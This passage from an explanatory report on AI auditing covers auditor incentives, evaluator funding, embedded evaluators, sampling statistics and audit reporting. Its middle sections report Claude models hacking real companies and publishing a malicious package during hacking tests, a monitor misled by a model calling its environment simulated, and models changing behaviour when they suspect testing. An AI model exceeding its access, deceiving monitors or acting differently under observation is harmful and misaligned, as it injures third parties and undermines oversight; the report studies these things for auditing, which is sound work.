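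Auditors under the old system were especially likely to report readings slightly below the limit, perhaps because a plant that passes narrowly attracts less attention than one with readings far below the limit. The table gives the share of particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Plants | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

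Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one. The same firm could evidently be fairly honest at one plant and much less honest at another, so the system probably mattered more than the auditors' character.

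About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants under the old one, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits might have changed very little if the regulator had never acted on reported violations.

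### What Gujarat does and doesn't prove

Plants were chosen at random for the new system, so Duflo and colleagues can attribute the improvement to the system as a whole. They can't say how much each part contributed, because every plant in the group got the same package. The accuracy bonus was added a year after the rest, and they found some non-experimental evidence that it helped. The Gujarat experiment doesn't prove that either central payment or the random assignment of auditors, on its own, makes auditors honest.

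Each part probably depends on the others. Without the repeat measurements, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe from the plant. Without random assignment, auditors would still win business by being known as lenient. Without an adequate fee, even an auditor whom the plant couldn't influence might skip the laboratory work.

The higher fee alone seems a poor explanation. Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all, while the average payment rose by 21,000. An auditor who expected no checks would therefore have made more money by inventing the readings.

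The repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy in AI audits. A second team could recount Brackwell's recommendations and compare its ratio with the first auditor's, but nobody can yet do the same for a judgment that the risk of catastrophe is low. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

There is also some weaker evidence of the same problem in finance. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two credit-rating agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more where the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business at stake.

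Governments have been slow to change who hires the auditor. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified that companies should have to rotate their auditors, but Congress left this out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act did put auditors of public companies under a new oversight body and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

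### Factory audits

Companies that buy from distant factories often rely on private "social auditors" to check working conditions against a code of conduct. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. They found that auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier, not the buyer, paid for the audit. Auditors also recorded fewer when the team had been to that supplier before, when its members had less experience or training, and when they were all men.

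Auditors may report fewer problems because there are fewer to find. A factory may have fixed what a returning team found last time, and suppliers who pay for their own audits may run better factories. The study has no independent recheck like the one in Gujarat, so it is weaker evidence that payment changes what auditors report. The results for auditors' training and sex are harder to attribute to differences between factories, because a team's makeup doesn't change a factory's conditions. Still, trained teams and teams that included women may have been sent to worse factories.

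These results suggest that auditing experience improves an auditor's work, but that familiarity with the company being audited may make it worse. The best auditor would then be someone experienced who is new to the company. Such people are probably scarce in frontier AI, because the field is young and a few developers have most of the models worth auditing.

### Who pays for AI evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) maps every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, to its evaluator and funders. Developers carried out 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The few visible outside evaluators recur across developers, and some get money from developers they help evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than chance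 would produce.

The 68% figure means that most of the evaluations in a system card come from the company with the most to gain from a good result. This is not improper in itself, because developers ought to test their own models. The company also decides which outside evaluations to cite. The mapping covers only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose, and it can't show whether any funder changed a result.

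Concentrated funding creates a risk even when none of the money comes from a developer, because an evaluator who falls out with one funder has few others to turn to. Funders may also have their own views. *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay on the politics of the field, points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that want governments to require evaluations. It also argues that frightening results attract more attention than reassuring ones. An evaluator independent of developers could therefore still have reasons to exaggerate a danger.

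One of the essay's examples is Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. According to the essay, he resolved the conflict, but by then it had arguably lost the bill's side a lot of political support. The essay's remedy is for government institutes and civil society groups to hire evaluators that are ordinary commercial firms with no part in policy. This is fairly close to the Gujarat arrangement, and would work only as long as developers didn't become the firms' main customers.

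METR can currently afford to refuse fees and rely on donations. Its list of updates records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have still given it access and free tokens, the units in which companies charge for model use. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its conflict-of-interest policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports.

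Refusing fees removes the most obvious pressure on METR, since it loses no income if a company dislikes a report. The free tokens restore a little of that pressure. METR can't pay salaries with them, but it would have to use donors' money to replace them, and it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model at all. However, METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without their involvement, so a company that stopped cooperating could still expect METR to test its released models.

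### The dispute over embedded evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company have the best access, but their independence is the most open to doubt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of such evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, suggested METR as an example of an evaluator, and cited the precedent of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees.

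Dario Amodei makes a good argument for bringing in outsiders. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but he admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Anthropic has also said that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial condition, but its operational independence is less clear because Anthropic supplies the team's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Accenture's independence is more questionable, since its planned billion-dollar investment in this work gives it a strong reason to keep Anthropic, its partner, happy.

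Other critics worry more that embedded auditors will become too friendly with the staff they audit. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, tells Krywko that he expects these auditors to get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and find it difficult to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrust Anthropic's right to redact the reports.

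Gyges thinks METR was already too close to Anthropic before anyone moved in. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

METR's funding is also indirectly linked to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of nonprofit AI work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. It funded the organisation that METR split off from, and later funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That programme gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof.

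The social ties are a more serious problem than the money. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million that METR raised, it is about a seventh of the total, and METR could probably survive without it. Friendships are harder to replace. Disclosing them is honest and useful, but readers still have to guess how much these ties affect METR's work. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public, which seems cheap and sensible.

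Gyges also says that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to check a company that employs thousands. Whether it is too small depends on the task. METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a year of one person's work, which may be enough for one well-chosen question but is nowhere near enough for the job Amodei described, which includes verifying safety practices across the company. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, and METR can't come close to that at even one large developer.

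Gyges is right that the comparison with banking fails on authority. Bank supervisors work for the state and a bank can't dismiss them, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. This leaves selection and dismissal largely with the company being audited, as in Gujarat before the experiment. Unlike the auditors there, METR earns nothing from being invited back.

### Whether auditors need to be close

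The usual reply to worries about capture is that auditors must know a frontier AI company well to judge it. Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Chiodo partly agrees, despite his warning about Friday drinks. In his experience, giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving none, because auditors most need access to people.

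METR's study, which ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, is an early test of this reply, though only an approximate one because it began a month before Amodei made his proposal. METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had little reason to object to this finding, since Amodei had already said publicly that progress was speeding up.

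*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a comparison that provides better evidence. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR could also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

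Nobody outside could have made that comparison. METR also said publicly that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold, so eleven weeks of close work evidently didn't silence it. But this was one engagement with a company that invited the scrutiny, and the kind of capture Chiodo describes probably takes longer than eleven weeks.

The study is also stronger evidence for giving auditors access to a company than for having them be close to its staff. METR needed a private report, internal data and about fifteen interviews, and it could have had these without sharing an office or a social circle with Anthropic's staff. Shorter visits have also worked. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities,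 according to the report.

Distance does not make auditors honest either. The auditors in Gujarat were supposed to spend only about three days a year at each plant, and many still reported false readings when the plant chose and paid them. This suggests that control over the auditor's job matters more than where the auditor works, though familiarity may also do some harm, judging by the factory audits. An evaluator could limit that harm by rotating the people it sends, but it would then have to teach each newcomer how the company works.

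Cotra, who works at METR, proposes a different protection, which is for evaluators to publish the evidence behind their conclusions. Other scientists could then tell which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it much harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. This is a good answer in principle, but it did not work very well in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders still have to take much of METR's judgment on trust.

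In November, Amodei (2026) suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators be one of five elements of a law on frontier AI. A law could stop a company from dismissing its evaluators without replacing them. But if the company still chose which evaluators to admit, it could replace a strict team with a lenient one, as the plants in Gujarat could before the experiment.

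## Sampling: how much a limited test can reveal

An independent auditor with full access can still miss a fault, because nobody can examine everything an AI system does. The auditor of a hiring tool might submit a few thousand made-up applications, while employers run millions of real ones through it. A frontier developer may hold hundreds of millions of transcripts of its models at work. Auditors therefore have to examine a sample, and readers need to know how much they can infer about the rest if the sample contains no faults.

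### The rule of three

Suppose Brackwell's hiring tool sometimes misreads the layout of an application and rejects the applicant for no good reason. Let p be the probability that it misreads a randomly chosen application. The auditor submits n applications that resemble the real ones. The tool reads any one of them correctly with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, it reads all n correctly with probability (1 − p)^n, so

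chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| True failure rate | 100 trials | 1,000 trials | 3,000 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |

Now suppose the tool reads every application correctly. To see how high p could still be, find the rate at which a completely clean test would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

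(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: after n trials with no failures, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. (After a single failure in n trials, the bound is about 4.7/n.)

If the auditor tries 3,000 applications and all of them pass, the bound is 1 in 1,000. If a million people apply through the tool in a year, that bound still allows up to 1,000 wrongful rejections. To lower the bound to 1 in a million, the auditor would need three million trials without a failure.

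The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test of this length would have shown a failure at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on how likely a high rate was before the test.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 applications consist of 30 layouts, each submitted 100 times under different names. If only the layout affects whether the tool misreads an application, the auditor has run only 30 independent trials, and by the rule of three, up to 10% of layouts could still fail.

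The formula also holds only if the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor notices only a fraction q of them, the chance of noticing at least one falls to 1 − (1 − pq)^n and the upper bound rises to 3/(nq). An auditor who notices half of the misreadings needs 6,000 clean trials to support a claim that would otherwise need 3,000. Even this is optimistic, because it treats the misses as random. If the auditor can't recognise one kind of misreading at all, more trials won't reveal it.

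### Choosing the sample

In a simple random sample, every application has the same chance of selection. The rule of three requires this kind of sample, which gives an unbiased estimate of the overall rate but is a poor way to study anything unusual. If 5% of Brackwell's applications are scanned documents, a random sample of 3,000 will include only about 150 of them.

An auditor who suspects that scans cause trouble can use a stratified sample, which means dividing the applications into groups and drawing a random sample from each. Say the auditor takes 1,500 typed applications and finds 3 misreadings (0.2%), then takes 1,500 scans and finds 30 (2%). To get the overall rate, the auditor weights each group by its real share:

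0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.29%

Dividing 33 failures by 3,000 applications would give 1.1%, nearly four times too high. Stratified sampling requires no extra tests here and gives both the overall rate and a decent estimate for the scans, but the auditor has to know the groups and their sizes in advance.

In a risk-directed sample, the auditor picks cases where failure seems likely. The auditor might collect the most awkward scans available, with two columns and faint print, and find that the tool misreads 40 out of 200. This is the quickest way to prove that the fault exists and to give Brackwell's engineers something to fix. But the 20% isn't the failure rate for applications in general, or even for scans, because the auditor chose these for being awkward and doesn't know how many others are as bad. For the same reason, a directed sample with no failures is hard to convert into an upper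 limit on the failure rate. It is better evidence than a random sample of the same size if the auditor guessed well where the faults were, but it may be worth very little otherwise.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

The largest published search of this kind in AI began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on July 21, 2026. Two days later, Anthropic started checking whether its own models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. By the next day, the company had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

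All three incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside firm. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

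Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, explains that the July scan used an AI agent to search transcripts, partly because the company wanted to disclose quickly. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model also turned out to have internet access. Staff found these in August while assembling material to share with METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

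Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged about 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others of similar or worse severity.

Would a random sample have done as well? Suppose Anthropic had picked 141,006 of the 481 million transcripts at random. Assume that the seven runs are the only ones of their kind, that each is one transcript, and that the reader would recognise any of them. The sample would cover 0.029% of the records, and

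chance of finding at least one of the seven = 1 − (1 − 141,006/481,000,000)^7 ≈ 0.2%

or about 1 in 490. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to read about 167 million transcripts. The assumption that there were only seven doesn't affect the conclusion much, because even if there had been 70, the sample would have had only a 2% chance of including one.

The directed search in July did better because Anthropic knew where to look. About 1 in 23,500 of the runs it selected involved a break-in, compared with 1 in 69 million across the whole collection. Even so, a random sample of 3,000 selected runs would have had only a 12% chance of including one of the six. These figures can't be used as rates for Claude's ordinary customers, because the records came from tests and training, and the models in the incidents ran without the safeguards of the public versions. The seven runs also aren't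 independent events, since four of them were repeats of one exercise with the same misleading name.

Directed search can miss problems because it depends on the searcher's idea of where they are. In July that idea was slightly wrong. Reading the 141,006 transcripts more carefully would probably not have helped, because the fourth incident seems to have been outside them.

### How far to trust the larger search

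The September search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but this is a small test. A search that caught only half of all incidents would still find four out of four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like before it ran the search, so it was more likely to find them than unfamiliar ones.

The company's tests of another monitor show how an AI checker can fail systematically. This monitor reviews transcripts after the fact for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident and would probably have missed the incident. The model kept writing that its environment was simulated, and Anthropic found that this reasoning led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50% of them. Running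 the original monitor on more transcripts like this one would have helped little, because it would have repeated the same mistake.

The September result was also limited to incidents of "similar or worse severity." In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, in which Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, run commands on a server through a software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data. Some involved US government sites. The company judged the impact to be minimal, so these cases don't contradict the September result, but they show that it didn't rule out less severe incidents. The four incidents also exclude one that the UK AI Security Institute had reported on August 4. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately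 given Mythos 5 internet access in that case.

Anthropic chose the records, ran the search with its own model and judged the severity of what it found, so none of this was an independent audit. It deserves credit for publishing the result, including its earlier mistake. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred. Anthropic found the missing transcripts only because it had to prepare material for METR, which had not yet investigated anything. This is an easily overlooked point in favor of audits, though it is only one case.

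### Rates from directed tests

After the incidents, Anthropic recreated the situation as a simulated hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. An automated auditor played the role of the environment and tried to elicit bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or faking an identity, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

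Anthropic warns that these rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, and that it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use, so they don't show that Mythos 5 does something terrible in four out of five hacking tasks. The comparison between models is more informative because they all faced the same sort of provocation. A gap as wide as 82% to 33% is probably real, but the gap between 31% and 33% is too small to indicate a difference.

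To estimate how often models in training had excused reckless, dishonest or risky acts on the grounds that the website or application was only simulated, the company used something close to a stratified sample. The researchers sampled episodes from families of tasks, had them graded, and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family. For certain interactive computer tasks, they estimated a rate of 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training and 0.14% late in it. Unlike the 82% figure, these estimates describe how often the behavior occurred in a known set of episodes.

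Directed tests work best when they come first and the auditor then measures rates. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog says that its case studies of misbehaving agents are meant to find concrete examples, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change, so that developers and evaluators can then measure similar failures. With Brackwell, an auditor could likewise use the awkward scans to learn what a misreading looks like and then count misreadings in a random sample.

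### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Some trials without a failure come closer to failing than others, a difference the rule of three ignores. A model that refuses a dangerous request might have had a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-billion chance of complying. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

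They call the chance that a given query produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and each gets one answer, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This becomes the earlier formula when all the probabilities are equal. In practice they differ enormously, and a few unusually effective queries often account for much of the risk. A test of 1,000 queries may include none of the highly effective ones that will appear among 100,000.

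The forecast is an extrapolation from the worst queries in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

and estimate the constants C and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. To see how this works, suppose that Q(100) is 10^(−6) and Q(1,000) is 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, by a third, while n has grown tenfold. If it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, then Q(10,000) is about 10^(−2.7), or 1 in 460, and Q(100,000) is about 10^(−1.8), or 1 in 60. A thousand queries that almost never produce the behaviour would thus warn the auditor that somewhere in 100,000 there is probably one that produces it fairly often.

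To test the method, the researchers generated requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, using Claude models that are now old. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give false comfort, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. When the researchers used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one failure overall, the method was off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

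An error of a factor of 20 is large, but most auditors would otherwise have only clean test results and no forecast. The method also predicted reasonably well whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, although those answers may be weak evidence of how it would act as an agent.

The forecast depends on the assumption about the tail, the small group of queries with the highest probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives some reason to expect the assumed pattern. The pattern roughly held over the range Jones and colleagues could check, at most a thousand times the size of the test, and they think it could extend much further. But if a model misbehaves only when a request contains a particular password, and the test doesn't include that password, the ten worst queries will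 show no sign of the problem and the forecast will be wrong, however good the fit looks.

The method also needs better access to the model than an ordinary test does. An auditor who can see the probabilities that the model assigns to words can calculate the chance of a specific answer in one step, but otherwise has to ask the same question many times. In their most realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, at least a million in total, to forecast results for a single model.

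They assumed throughout that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. Anthropic's incidents show how badly this assumption can fail. Before the incidents came to light, the company had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its bounds, so extrapolating from its existing tests could not have been expected to predict what happened.

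### When a model suspects a test

Even well-chosen test questions can be unrepresentative if the model treats them as a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by Apollo Research and MATS, a research training programme, which found that models could tell tests from real use almost as well as people could, though they overestimated how often they were being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested, and that evaluators conceded one of the tests was "somewhat clumsy".

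The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent appear to be weakening, based on the institute's tests of unreleased models. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

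A model that suspects it is being tested can make the test much less informative. Suppose, pessimistically, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, so the auditor learns only from the other trials. If it suspects a test in 90% of 3,000 clean trials, only 300 useful trials remain, and the rule of three gives a bound of 3/300, or 1%. The bound on failures in a million uses rises from 1,000 to 10,000. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may dismiss it or behave the same way regardless, but the auditor usually can't tell how much smaller.

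Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the model believed that something about the situation was fake in every run where it took a severely harmful action. A model may be more reckless in a test than outside it because it thinks nobody real can get hurt, in which case the test would overstate the danger. But a model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 wrongly described the real internet as a simulation and attacked it.

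Models also respond to who seems to be asking. In an August 2026 study for Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities: 70 famous people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. The tasks included predicting its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimating its chance of solving a hard problem, grading an answer and handling a borderline request.

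With the famous AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale. The effects were larger for some of these people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, its confidence fell by 5 percentage points and it was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. With Emily Bender, it was 14 percentage points more likely to treat one as suspicious.

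The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families, and 22 of the models reported lower confidence to her (significantly lower in 16). They had picked her because her effect was among the largest, so the size of the shift reflects how she was chosen. When they repeated the full test with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, she ranked only 45th of the 280. The agreement across so many models is harder to dismiss as a result of that selection.

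None of these shifts is dangerous in itself, and the study is about models recognizing users, not tests. But it matters to auditors because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, puts a logged-in user's email address where the model can read it, so an evaluator at a well-known safety group may unintentionally reveal the audit to the model. An auditor could run half of the tests under ordinary names and compare the results. This would take little extra work, and a large difference would itself be worth reporting.

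Reading the model's reasoning is a less reliable remedy. In the main experiment, Claude mentioned a possible evaluation in only 1.5% of trials and the user's identity in 0.84%, even though its behaviour shifted. Some older models mentioned the user much more often; GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a newer model failed to notice a test just because its reasoning doesn't mention one.

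### Sampling real use

One response is to study what models do outside tests. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that "testing environments cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors need a way to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that they are observing it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and helped write the study of user identities, objects that having people evaluate random interactions doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems.

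For common faults, Chiodo has the better argument. If Brackwell's tool treats women applying for warehouse jobs unfairly, a few thousand real decisions will show it, and the tool can't have changed its behaviour for a test. Auditors can also use data from real use to check their tests. If a model misbehaves much more often with customers than in the laboratory, it has probably been detecting when it is being tested.

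Steinhardt's objection is much stronger for rare and severe failures. A random sample of 141,006 transcripts would almost certainly have missed every one of Anthropic's incidents, and people could not read nearly that many. Auditors also can't sample real use before a model is in use, and any catastrophe they find in a sample will already have happened. Yet Anthropic's pre-release tests didn't predict the incidents either. The company found them by searching records of what its models had done, looking where trouble was most likely. Those records came from exercises that the models often took for simulations, so they aren't quite what Chiodo has in mind. Still, directed searches of real use seem more promising than random ones for failures of this kind.

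Auditors already rely on real use in a looser way. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This is sensible evidence because weeks of public use involve far more trials than any test, but it includes only the incidents that somebody notices. In January, before that review, an early version of the same model had broken into real systems during a test, and Anthropic didn't find out until August. That version lacked the usual safeguards, so the incident doesn't refute METR's conclusion about the public version, but it does mean that an absence of reported incidents is weaker evidence than the number of uses would suggest.

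## Reports, levels of assurance and redactions

Most people who rely on an audit never meet the auditor or see the evidence, so they depend on the report. If an auditor suspects that the model recognised a test but leaves this out, readers won't know. A good report gives them enough information to judge how much to trust the conclusion.

### What a stranger needs to know

A useful report on Brackwell's hiring tool would cover at least these points:

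| Item | What the auditor would write |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 3.2, differences by sex, US applications from January to June |
| Criteria | The lower selection rate must be at least four-fifths of the higher, for all jobs together and for each large job category |
| Access | Application records, recommendations, made-up applications and two engineers, but not the underlying model |
| Method | Recalculated the selection rates from the records after removing 100 duplicates |
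| Conclusion | Passes for all jobs together, fails for warehouse supervisors with a ratio of 0.67 |
| Confidence | The 95% range for the 0.67 is 0.50 to 0.89 |
| Withheld | The names of the employers that received the applications |

The confidence row takes some calculation. The 0.67 comes from 60 recommendations among 600 women and 120 among 800 men, and another batch of similar applicants would give a somewhat different ratio by chance. Statisticians usually handle this through the logarithm of the ratio, which here has a standard error of about

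√((1 − 0.10)/60 + (1 − 0.15)/120) ≈ 0.149

The 95% range is then 0.67 × e^(±1.96 × 0.149), or 0.50 to 0.89. All of it is below 1, so the tool very probably does favor men for this job. But the range includes 0.8, so although the tool failed the rule on these applicants, the auditor can't be sure it would fail on next year's. The hospital chain would want to know both facts, and a report that said only "fails" would leave out the uncertainty about next year.

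Withholding the employers' names is harmless in this example because the names don't affect the ratio. If Brackwell had made the auditor delete the warehouse figures, that row would be the most important one in the report.

### What published evaluations leave out

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed the audit card to make this kind of disclosure routine. They ask evaluators to report who they are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the evaluation's limitations. The card can also include an expiry condition, such as substantial further training of the model.

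The researchers then scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025. A report got 0 for an item it omitted, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The averages were highest for limitations (1.30), scope (1.25) and method (1.15). They were lowest for access and resources (0.35) and for the selection and payment of the evaluators (0.15). Thirteen of the 20 reports had nothing on access, and 17 had nothing on selection or payment.

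Many of these were developers' reports on their own models, where the question of who chose the evaluator hardly arises. That explains some of the 0.15, but the seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes also all scored zero on this item. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work, and METR's more recent reports disclose much more. The gaps still matter, because a reader who doesn't know what the evaluator could see or who paid for the work can't make allowances for either. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 governance frameworks and found that most lacked guidance on rigorous reporting.

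### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance, which reflect how thoroughly they looked. The wording of the conclusion shows which level applies.

Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states the conclusion positively, for example that the accounts are fairly presented. The yearly audit of a company's accounts gives this level of assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, much of it asking questions and checking whether the figures look plausible, so the risk of a wrong conclusion is higher. The auditor then says only that nothing came up to suggest the accounts are materially wrong. Reviews of half-year accounts usually give limited assurance.

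Suppose version 3.3 of Brackwell's tool passes its new audit. A conclusion with reasonable assurance might read:

> In our opinion, version 3.3 met the four-fifths rule in all material respects.

With limited assurance it would be:

> Based on the procedures we performed, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that version 3.3 did not meet the four-fifths rule in all material respects.

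To write the first sentence, the auditor would recalculate the ratios and compare a sample of the records with the employers' files, in case Brackwell had left out some applicants. To write the second, the auditor might read Brackwell's calculation, ask the engineers how they did it and check that the result is consistent with last year's. Both sentences sound like a pass, and a hospital manager in a hurry could easily treat them as equivalent.

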